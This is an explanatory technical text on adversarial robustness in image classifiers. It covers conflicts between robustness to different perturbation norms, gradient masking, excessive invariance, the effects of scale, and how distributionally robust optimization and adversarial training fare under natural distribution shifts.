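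A network can still be robust to attacks that no proof covers. Singh and colleagues trained a small vision transformer only on L-infinity noise of size 4/255. It correctly classified 48.1 percent of pictures under that noise, 50.4 percent under L2 attacks of size 2, and 26.7 percent under L1 attacks of size 75. Almost none of its L2 robustness can be explained by the L2 attacks contained within the L-infinity range it was trained on.

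Proofs of robustness carry over much less. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) examined CIFAR-10 networks whose robustness a program can certify for individual pictures. A network with L-infinity certificates at 8/255 had L2 certificates, at size 0.5, for only 6.0 percent of pictures. A network built for L2 certificates had no L-infinity certificates. These figures understate real robustness. The program overestimates how far a change to a picture can move the network's outputs, so a picture without a certificate may still be safe.

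### Few large weights or many small ones

Linear models show the simplest reason for a conflict. They add up weighted inputs, as the three-pixel cat classifier does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, derives the most harmful change for such a model. An L-infinity attacker moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 attacker puts the whole change of size ε into the input with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by ε times that one absolute weight.

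A model should put its weight on a few reliable inputs to resist L-infinity noise, but spread the weight over many inputs to resist L1 changes.

The cat classifier is a small example of this. One training step on L-infinity noise changed its weights from (2, −1, 1) to (2.1, −0.75, 1). The sum of the absolute weights fell from 4 to 3.85, which helps against L-infinity noise, but the largest weight rose from 2 to 2.1, so an L1 change of 0.3 can now lower the score by 0.63 instead of 0.60. The cat's score without an attack rose by more than this extra 0.03, from 0.3 to 0.43, so its score under the L1 attack improved from −0.3 to −0.2, but the model still gets the attacked picture wrong.

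More training doesn't remove this specialization, even in a simple model. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves this for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on data that a flat boundary can separate. When training uses L-infinity attacks, the weights converge, at any constant step size, to a direction that depends on the size of the attack. Ordinary training converges instead to the direction that leaves the widest margin around the unaltered data.

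### Attacks that exclude each other

Deep networks are not linear, so one might hope that a sufficiently clever network could resist both kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a kind of data for which no classifier can. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

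Here $p_0$ is at least 0.5 and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, and all the features are independent given the label.

In an example with invented numbers, the label is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the strong feature matches the label 95 percent of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.04 for cats and −0.04 for dogs. A single weak feature identifies the animal correctly only 51.6 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only about three times in 100,000.

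A dense attack shifts every weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label, while a sparse attack changes a single feature by 2.

| Classifier | No attack | Dense attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.997% | 0.003% | 99.997% |

The dense attack changes the mean of the weak features from 0.04 to −0.04. Even if it also shifted the strong feature by 0.08, that feature would only drop from 1 to 0.92. The sparse attack can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but changing one weak feature by 2 moves the average of all 10,000 by only 0.0002.

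Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. An input whose strong feature is typical of cats and whose weak features are typical of dogs could be a cat after the dense attack or a dog after the sparse attack. Both attacks produce exactly the same distribution of such inputs, so a classifier can't determine from the input which animal it was.

The proof turns this into a sum. Let $a$ be the probability that a classifier answers "cat" on these inputs, and let $b$ be the probability that it answers "cat" on the reverse mixture, with a dog-like strong feature and cat-like weak features. The dense attack turns cats into inputs of the $a$ kind and dogs into inputs of the $b$ kind, so accuracy is $\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-b)$. The sparse attack does the opposite, and accuracy is $\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-a)$. Together,

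$$\tfrac12(1+a-b)+\tfrac12(1+b-a)=1.$$

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a classifier's average accuracy over L-infinity attacks of size $2\eta$ and L1 attacks of size 2 can't exceed 50 percent, which it could also reach by always giving the same answer. A classifier with 95 percent accuracy against one attack therefore has at most 5 percent against the other. They call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

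The proof holds even for a classifier with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of the distribution. But it requires attacks of these sizes, which are just large enough to make each group of features look like the opposite class. If the dense attack in the illustration shifts features by only 0.02, the average of the weak features still gives the right answer 97.7 percent of the time. That average also withstands the sparse attack, so one classifier can resist both.

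Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features on a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, such as the 49 positions within three pixels in each direction. A model that looks for the strong feature in one place can miss it after it moves, and a model that uses only the weak features fails under L-infinity noise. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

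### The conflict in trained networks

To look for the same conflict in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. The attack sizes were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. In joint training, the network learned either from all three attacked versions of each picture or only from the most harmful one. The results, in percent correct:

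| Trained on | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three, worst case for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three versions | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Most harmful version | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Neither L-infinity training nor L1 training protected against the other's attacks, as in the theorem. Protection transferred well between L1 and L2, with fractions of 0.84 from L2 to L1 and 0.67 from L1 to L2. Joint training beat every specialist in the last column but reached only about 50 percent. If robustness to the different attacks did not conflict, one network could have matched the best specialist against each attack and withstood all three on up to 71.8 percent of pictures.

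The conflict was much milder on CIFAR-10. A network trained only against L-infinity noise of size 4/255 classified 71.0 percent of pictures correctly under that attack, and one trained only against L1 changes of size 2,000/255 classified 66.2 percent correctly under its own. The better of the networks trained against both attacks withstood both on 61.1 percent of pictures, compared with a possible 66.2 percent, the lower of the two single-attack scores.

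Jiang and colleagues break down the error against two attacks together into the error under the more damaging attack plus the share of pictures that withstand that attack but not the other. For this CIFAR-10 network, L1 was the more damaging attack, with an error of 37.5 percent, and only another 1.4 percent of pictures withstood L1 but not L-infinity. Most pictures therefore withstood both attacks or neither. Some pictures may be easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

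A network that withstands two attacks separately may still fail against a mixture of them. For example, an attacker can rotate a picture slightly and then add weak noise, making a change that neither attack could make alone. For networks trained on both rotations and L-infinity noise, such mixtures cut accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST and from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

### Gradient masking

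The poor MNIST result occurred partly because the training attacks failed to find harmful changes. Most attack programs use the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, to decide which pixels to change. Gradient masking occurs when that slope is flat or misleading even though a harmful change exists nearby, so the attack misses it.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first layer of an L-infinity-trained network. MNIST pixels are mostly 0 or 1, and the layer had learned filters that output zero for any pixel value below 0.3. L-infinity noise of size 0.3 can't raise a black pixel past that threshold, but L1 and L2 attacks can, by changing a few pixels by a large amount. However, the filter is flat at 0, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise.

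As a result, a standard gradient-based L2 attack left this network with 78.1 percent accuracy. An attack that uses only the network's predictions, without gradients, left it with 14.0 percent.

The jointly trained networks learned the same thresholds. Their training attacks missed many harmful L1 and L2 changes, so training could reach a low loss without making the networks robust to them. The gap between 52 and 72 percent on MNIST therefore reflects both a real conflict and a training failure. CIFAR-10 gives a cleaner estimate of the conflict, because gradient-based L1 attacks worked better there than the gradient-free one. The results there suggest that it reduces robustness by about five percentage points for this pair of attacks.

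### Ignoring changes that matter

Robustness training relies on the assumption that no allowed change alters the true label. If an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, a network that answers "3" for every allowed change will get the 5 wrong. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes how networks can be too insensitive, or invariant, to changes that matter, which is the opposite of the usual weakness of being too sensitive to changes that don't.

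A simple MNIST defence shows how protecting against one attack can create a weakness to another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considers a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and the rest black. This removes most L-infinity noise. But an attacker can draw a faint 4 that people can easily read but that turns into a 1 after the conversion, so the classifier receives the same input for both digits.

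Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this weakness on 100 MNIST digits. For each one, their program found a similar training picture of a different digit, aligned the two with small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like the other picture, within a set limit. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program changed about 26 pixels per picture, at least 70 percent of raters agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 pictures. When it could change each pixel by no more than 0.3, they agreed on a new label for 21 pictures, and with a limit of 0.4, for 37.

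They then ran several networks on the pictures whose label had changed for people. These are the shares on which each network agreed with the new label:

| Change to the picture | Ordinary network | Trained on L-infinity, 0.3 | Trained on L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

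Robustness training made the networks worse at detecting all three kinds of change. Only the 0 percent entry involves changes within the network's training limit, so the harm carried over to other types and sizes of change. In another test, a network trained on L-infinity noise of size 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on label-changing edits of size 0.3 or more. Training protects against ordinary attacks only slightly beyond the training limit, but the insensitivity it causes extends further.

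Even a proof of robustness does not prevent this failure. One MNIST network was certified to keep at least 87 percent of its test answers correct under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4, where "correct" meant matching the original label. On the 100 automatically edited digits, it matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but people's new labels only 63 percent of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it covered too large a set of changes, including some that changed which digit people saw.

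Such a network can still do well on the ordinary test set because datasets contain simple patterns that help predict the label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and L-infinity noise of 0.4 can't change that number much. A person wouldn't define an 8 by its number of bright pixels, but MNIST's tidy, centred digits include few images that would reveal the mistake.

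Photographs have the same problem in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A limit of 19 would require the network to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, while a smaller limit would exclude some harmless noise. The researchers also proved that constructing a distance measure that always matches people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

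A change of 19 is far above the usual L2 limit of 2, so the pineapple alone doesn't show that current limits are too large. CIFAR-10 provides better evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people pictures that a strong attack had altered to fool their best network, at the standard L-infinity size of 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 percent of attacked pictures. Some apparent failures of robustness at that size are therefore correct responses to a changed picture.

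### Does the theory describe photographs?

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real pictures, so the theorem doesn't show that vulnerability is inevitable in practice. They suspect that real networks rely on superficial patterns that share some properties with the weak features.

Their own CIFAR-10 results only partly fit the theorem. L-infinity training transferred poorly to L1 attacks, giving 16.4 percent accuracy compared with 66.2 percent for L1 training, a transfer fraction of 0.25. *Auto-ART* also reports that L1 attacks are the weak point of L-infinity-trained models. But L1 training gave 53.4 percent accuracy against L-infinity attacks, compared with 71.0 percent for L-infinity training, a fraction of 0.75. If robustness to one attack excluded robustness to the other, the L1-trained model would have had little accuracy against L-infinity attacks.

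The asymmetry also appears with attacks that aren't defined by a limit on pixel changes. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training a network on one attack for three more passes through the data changed its robustness to every other attack. Training on pixel noise improved robustness to most attacks that imitate natural changes to a picture, but training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to pixel noise. Part of the loss may be forgetting, which Dai and colleagues observed when they trained on one new attack after another.

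Network design matters too, which is hard to explain from the geometry of the attacks alone. Singh and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network called ConvNeXt-T, which cuts the picture into separate patches, with two layers of overlapping filters. Both versions trained on the same L-infinity noise:

| First layer | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patches | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
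| Overlapping filters | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The new layers hardly changed robustness to the training attack but added about ten points against each of the others. So on photographs, protection against L1 and L2 attacks could improve without giving up L-infinity robustness. The theorem describes a conflict that can occur, and the MNIST results come close to it, but these networks had not reached such a limit on photographs.

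### More data and larger networks

More training pictures and larger networks help a good deal with photographs, though they could not remove the conflict if photographs behaved exactly like Tramèr and Boneh's data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images, using only L-infinity attacks. It reached 71.0 percent accuracy against L-infinity noise of size 4/255 on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also beat the best earlier L-infinity-trained networks by 14.2 points against L2 attacks and 12.9 points against L1 attacks, neither of which it had trained on.

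Increasing the network's size improved robustness to the unseen attacks at least as much as to the training attack. We can't tell whether the transfer fraction rose without an equally large network trained directly on L1 or L2 attacks, because that network might have gained just as much.

Recent theory also predicts that more training data will help, but that attacks will still differ in how much error they cause. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that as the number of training examples per input dimension grows, the error from attacks that preserve the true label falls faster than the error from all attacks within the same size limit. L2 attacks still cause more errors than L-infinity attacks, even after adjusting for the different sizes of change they permit.

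*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments that used L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. More examples, or a stronger signal relative to the noise, reduced the error on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but accuracy was still lower than with a single type of attack.

Making a network robust to even one type of attack through scale alone takes a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures and fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached 74 percent accuracy under L-infinity noise of size 8/255, and the curves level off near 90 percent, which is about human accuracy. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, even with unlimited data. Better training methods could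 reduce the computation needed, but the last 10 percent consists mostly of pictures whose correct label the noise has changed, so a network should not keep the old label.

Withstanding several types of attack at once is still harder than withstanding one. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each picture to a suitable combination of specialist parts. On CIFAR-100, the network withstood L1 attacks on 28.4 percent of pictures, but it withstood all three types, L1, L2 and L-infinity, on 18.2 percent. More than a third of the pictures that were safe from L1 attacks were vulnerable to at least one of the other two types.

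## Does robustness training help when the data themselves change?

An attacker alters inputs one at a time, but deployed models more often face a change in the whole stream of data, such as when a camera starts running at night or a lender opens in a new state. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) works well against such shifts when the designer knows roughly what will change. It does little for kinds of data that are missing from training. Adversarial training helps with a few natural shifts in photographs, but it can also make a network rely more on misleading backgrounds.

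### Three uncertainty sets

DRO looks for model settings $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $Q$ is any distribution in it. The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ decides which shifts the model prepares for.

One option is to reweight the training data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use an f-divergence ball, which contains every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

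$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]\le\rho .$$

$P$ is the training distribution, and $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of an example. The function $f$ is convex and equals zero when that factor is 1, so larger changes in weight increase the divergence more. A common choice is the chi-squared divergence, with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$.

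Another option is to use a Wasserstein ball, which contains the distributions reachable by shifting the training examples by up to a set average distance. The designer chooses the distance metric, such as the L2 distance between two pictures.

The third option, Group DRO, is to define groups in advance, such as photos from different cameras, and let their proportions vary freely. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group.

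Adversarial training is a special case of the Wasserstein approach. It limits the largest distance that any example moves, instead of the average distance. Each picture can then move by up to ε whatever happens to the others, so the worst case separates into one search per picture:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|r_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+r_i),y_i\big).$$

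$W_\infty$ is the distance that counts only the largest move, $\hat P$ is the set of $n$ training examples, and the labels stay fixed. The right-hand side is the adversarial training objective. A limit on the average move gives more freedom to an attacker, who can move one picture in a hundred by 100ε and leave the rest unchanged.

### Day, night and snow

Suppose 90 percent of the training photos show daytime scenes, 10 percent show night scenes, and none show snow. With the chi-squared divergence, raising the share of night photos to $q$ costs

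$$D_f=\frac{(q-0.1)^2}{0.18}.$$

A radius $\rho$ of 0.5 allows up to 40 percent night photos, and a radius of 4.5 allows up to 100 percent. If the model has a loss of 0.2 on every day photo and 1 on every night photo, ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is 0.28. DRO with a radius of 0.5 minimizes the worst-case average, which is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. An improvement on night photos therefore counts four times as much as in ordinary training.

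Snowy photos have zero weight in training, and multiplying that weight by any factor leaves it at zero. The model could therefore get every snowy photo wrong without changing its worst-case loss, however large the radius. Group DRO with day and night as its groups has the same limitation.

A Wasserstein ball can include snow if snowy photos are close enough to the training photos. If snow changes each of the 150,528 numbers in a photo by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, the snowy photo is at an L2 distance of about 58 from the original, far beyond the usual limit of 2 in adversarial training. If the limit of 2 applies instead to the average distance across all photos, the attacker can make about 3.4 percent of them (2/58) snowy. Snow might be much closer in a metric based on what a picture shows, but such metrics are hard to construct.

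| Change in the photos | f-divergence ball | Wasserstein ball, L2 metric | Mixtures of day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| More night photos | Included if ρ is large enough | Included only if ε is large, since day and night photos are far apart | Included, at any share |
| Faint noise on every photo | Excluded, because the noisy photos are new | Included | Excluded |
| Many snowy photos | Excluded at any ρ | Included only if ε is very large | Excluded |

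### Typed digits among handwritten ones

Duchi and Namkoong's experiment on digits closely resembles this example. They trained classifiers on 60,000 pictures, mostly handwritten digits, and replaced up to 10 percent of them with typed digits. The classifiers had no information about which pictures were typed. These are the error rates on typed digits, in percent:

| Share of typed digits in training | Ordinary training | DRO, ρ = 50 | Share of errors that DRO removed |
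|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 14% |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 14% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 71% |

In the top row, typed digits correspond to snow, and DRO hardly helps. It reduced errors on typed nines from 30.1 to 26.0 percent but raised errors on typed sixes from 35.6 to 38.4 percent. Ordinary training with 60 typed digits added to the training set worked much better than DRO without them. DRO was most useful when typed digits were a real minority in the data. It lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points.

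Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) guarantees that the average loss under any distribution in the uncertainty set will not exceed the worst-case value. Duchi and Namkoong point out that this does not guarantee a better result than ordinary training on a shift that isn't the worst one. A model trained for the worst case may do slightly worse than an ordinarily trained model on the shift that actually occurs.

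In the chi-squared case, as long as no example's weight falls to zero, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. For the day and night photos, that is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, the same as before. DRO can therefore raise the average loss to make the loss more even across examples.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the data shift. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a classification task in which the true boundary between two classes rotated between training and testing. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation, but the most cautious version of DRO did best when the rotation was large. The loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so part of DRO's advantage may come from less confident scores rather than more correct answers.

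DRO can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to shifts. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3 to 17 percent, but it also raised overall accuracy from 28 to 38 percent. An answer counted as correct if the true breed was among the model's five best guesses. The researchers suspect that the overall gain came from regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

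### When DRO amounts to ordinary training

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved another weakness of reweighting individual examples within an f-divergence ball. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution also has the fewest in the worst case, unless the worst-case error rate has already reached 100 percent. This is because the worst-case distribution shifts weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the amount it can shift depends only on the total share of wrong answers.

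Here is how that works out for two classifiers of day and night photos. The first gets every day photo right and every night photo wrong, and the second gets 12 percent of each kind wrong:

| Error rate | Fails on all night photos | Fails on 12% of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 10% | 12% |
| Worst case in the f-divergence ball, ρ = 0.5 | 40% | 44.5% |
| Worst group | 100% | 12% |

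DRO with an f-divergence ball selects the first classifier, although it is useless at night, because a ten percent error rate counts the same whether the errors are scattered or all in one place. Group DRO selects the second classifier.

In practice, training uses smoother losses. Hu and colleagues proved that, with common ones, DRO still arrives at the best classifier for the training distribution if the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known. For a limited model with finite data and two classes, every point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. A steeper loss gives more influence to large errors, including those on mislabelled examples.

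These theorems allow DRO and ordinary training to produce different classifiers, as they did on typed digits, but the DRO classifier is not necessarily more robust.

Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on eight datasets, testing linear classifiers under the most harmful change in class proportions. DRO that could reweight any example had a lower average error than ordinary training on two datasets, the same error on one, and a higher error on five. DRO that could reweight only whole classes had a lower error on seven of the eight. On the Adult census dataset, it reduced the error in this test from 30.4 to 19.1 percent but raised the error without a shift from 15.3 to 18.7 percent.

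### Groups that the designer names

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made group DRO well known. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. The rarest of the four combinations of bird and background is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

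The other two datasets also contain misleading shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a tempting but unreliable clue. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
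|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On its own, Group DRO made almost no difference on two of the datasets. A large network can memorize every training example, even the rare ones, which leaves all groups with nearly zero training loss. Group DRO then has no worst group left to improve, although the network still fails on new examples from the rare group. Stopping training early prevents this memorization. A strong penalty on large weights also worked for the two image datasets, but not for MultiNLI.

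Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO gives no improvement without such regularization, although their own Waterbirds result rose from 60.0 to 76.9 percent without it. With regularization, the gains are large on all three datasets, but average accuracy is one to four points lower than for ordinary networks trained to the end.

All of these tests use the same groups the network trained on, in different proportions. A high score on waterbirds over land is therefore evidence of protection against a known disturbance. The experiments do not test whether the network would recognize a waterbird against a background absent from training, such as a car park.

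### How large should the uncertainty set be?

Theory has offered little help with this choice until recently. Many guarantees for DRO assume that the uncertainty set shrinks as the training data grow, which makes DRO a safeguard against sampling error and not against real shifts. Others cover only the worst distribution in the set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the error on one particular target distribution. Their bound for a Wasserstein ball has the form

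$$\text{excess loss}\ \le\ K\cdot(\text{distance from the ball to the target})\ +\ \text{penalty}(\varepsilon)\ +\ \text{terms that do not depend on }\varepsilon,$$

where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. Suppose the target lies at a distance of 5 from the training distribution. With ordinary training, the first term is $5K$. With a ball of radius 2, the nearest distribution in the ball is 3 away from the target, so the term falls to $3K$. A radius of 5 removes it completely. But the penalty grows with the radius, because the model also has to prepare for many distributions that will never occur.

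The best radius therefore depends on the size of the shift, which a designer often doesn't know. Li and colleagues found that DRO compares well with a rival method, robust satisficing, when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. They based these findings on comparisons of upper bounds and supported them with simulations of stock ordering.

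### The same input with a different answer

When the data include more night photos, the inputs change, which researchers call an X-shift. In a Y|X-shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, two people with the same age, education and job may earn very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico.

Y|X-shifts are the main problem in tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model lost more than eight points of accuracy. In 87 percent of the pairs, Y|X-shifts accounted for more than half of the loss. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) analysed 7,650 pairs and also found Y|X-shifts to be more common in tables, whereas X-shifts are more common in images. Tables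 often leave out information needed to predict the answer, while an image usually contains everything needed to name the object.

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on seven such shifts, using more than 86,000 configurations. The ranking of the methods changed from shift to shift. DRO methods were sensitive to their settings and varied a lot in performance. Ensembles of decision trees, which have no special protection against shifts, were competitive.

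Better data can do more than a better training method. In Liu and colleagues' income example, a model trained in California was 81.7 percent accurate there and 71.4 percent accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding one variable, how well a person speaks English, reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Without that variable, no reweighting of the Californians could achieve this, because the model could not tell apart people with different answers.

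Image classification has a similar result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison of eight algorithms that learn from several sources of data and are then tested on a new source. Ordinary training did at least as well as these algorithms.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial shifts carries over to natural ones, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. The natural shifts used unmodified pictures, such as a second ImageNet test set that other researchers collected later (ImageNetV2) or photographs of household objects in people's homes (ObjectNet). The artificial shifts included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks.

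More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness. The researchers therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy under a shift from accuracy on the standard test. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

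Suppose ordinary models with 80 percent accuracy on the standard test get 68 percent on the shifted one, and those with 70 percent get 56. If a robustness method lowers a model's standard accuracy from 80 to 70 percent and its shifted accuracy from 68 to 60, its effective robustness is 4 points, measured from the 56 percent expected of an ordinary model. But accuracy on the shifted data has still fallen by 8 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and a useful method should improve both measures.

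On ImageNetV2, the ordinary models lay almost exactly on the curve, and most robustness methods did not move a model above it. The researchers also compared models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with their effective robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so robustness to attacks did not predict robustness on newly collected photographs.

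Adversarial training helped most with changes that resemble small perturbations. One test used neighbouring video frames, which people can barely tell apart, and scored each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy, so an ordinary model was still the better choice for labelling these videos.

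The result was more favourable on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. A painted dog differs from any photograph by much more than the small pixel perturbations used in training, so those perturbations cannot explain the gain directly. Adversarial training may have made the model depend less on fine texture and more on shape, which a painting preserves better.

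### Misleading backgrounds

Adversarial training can do harm if it makes a network prefer cues that are affected by a shift in the data. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi studied this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks that covered two network designs, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and five sizes of each attack.

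A small calculation shows why the type of attack matters. Suppose a model can use two features to recognize a bird: its shape, which is always reliable, and the background, which is reliable only in the training data. Both equal +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The model can put a weight of 1 on shape, or a weight of ½ on each feature. Both choices give a score of 1 for a waterbird, but an attack of size ε lowers it by different amounts:

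| Weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack | Score with a misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | ε | ε | ε | 1 |
| Half shape, half background | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε | 0 |

Spreading the weight across features weakens L1 attacks, as in the earlier linear models. It also weakens L2 attacks, so training against either encourages the model to use the background. L-infinity training has this effect only when the background feature has a larger scale. If that feature equals +3 or −3, a weight of ⅓ gives the same score as a weight of 1 on a feature that equals +1 or −1, and an L-infinity attack has a third of the effect. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear regression model.

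Their networks mostly followed it. One test placed objects on backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Accuracy fell more between the two than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten L2-trained networks, but for only five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones. One L2-trained network lost 18.9 percent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 percent for an ordinary network of the same design. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was larger for all ten L2-trained networks and six of the L-infinity-trained ones.

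L2-trained networks can be the worst choice when backgrounds change, even though, as noted earlier, L2 training protects against more kinds of attack than L-infinity training does.

The adversarially trained networks also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks did on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual rooms and positions. This comparison is less convincing than the background tests because less accurate networks may lose a larger share of their accuracy on ObjectNet even without adversarial training. A simple ratio, unlike effective robustness, doesn't correct for that.

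A misleading cue can even protect a network from attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green depending on the class. The more reliably the tint indicated the class in training, the better the network withstood attacks on pictures that kept the tint. Accuracy under attack can therefore rise because a network relies on the tint, which would also make it fail when the tint changed.

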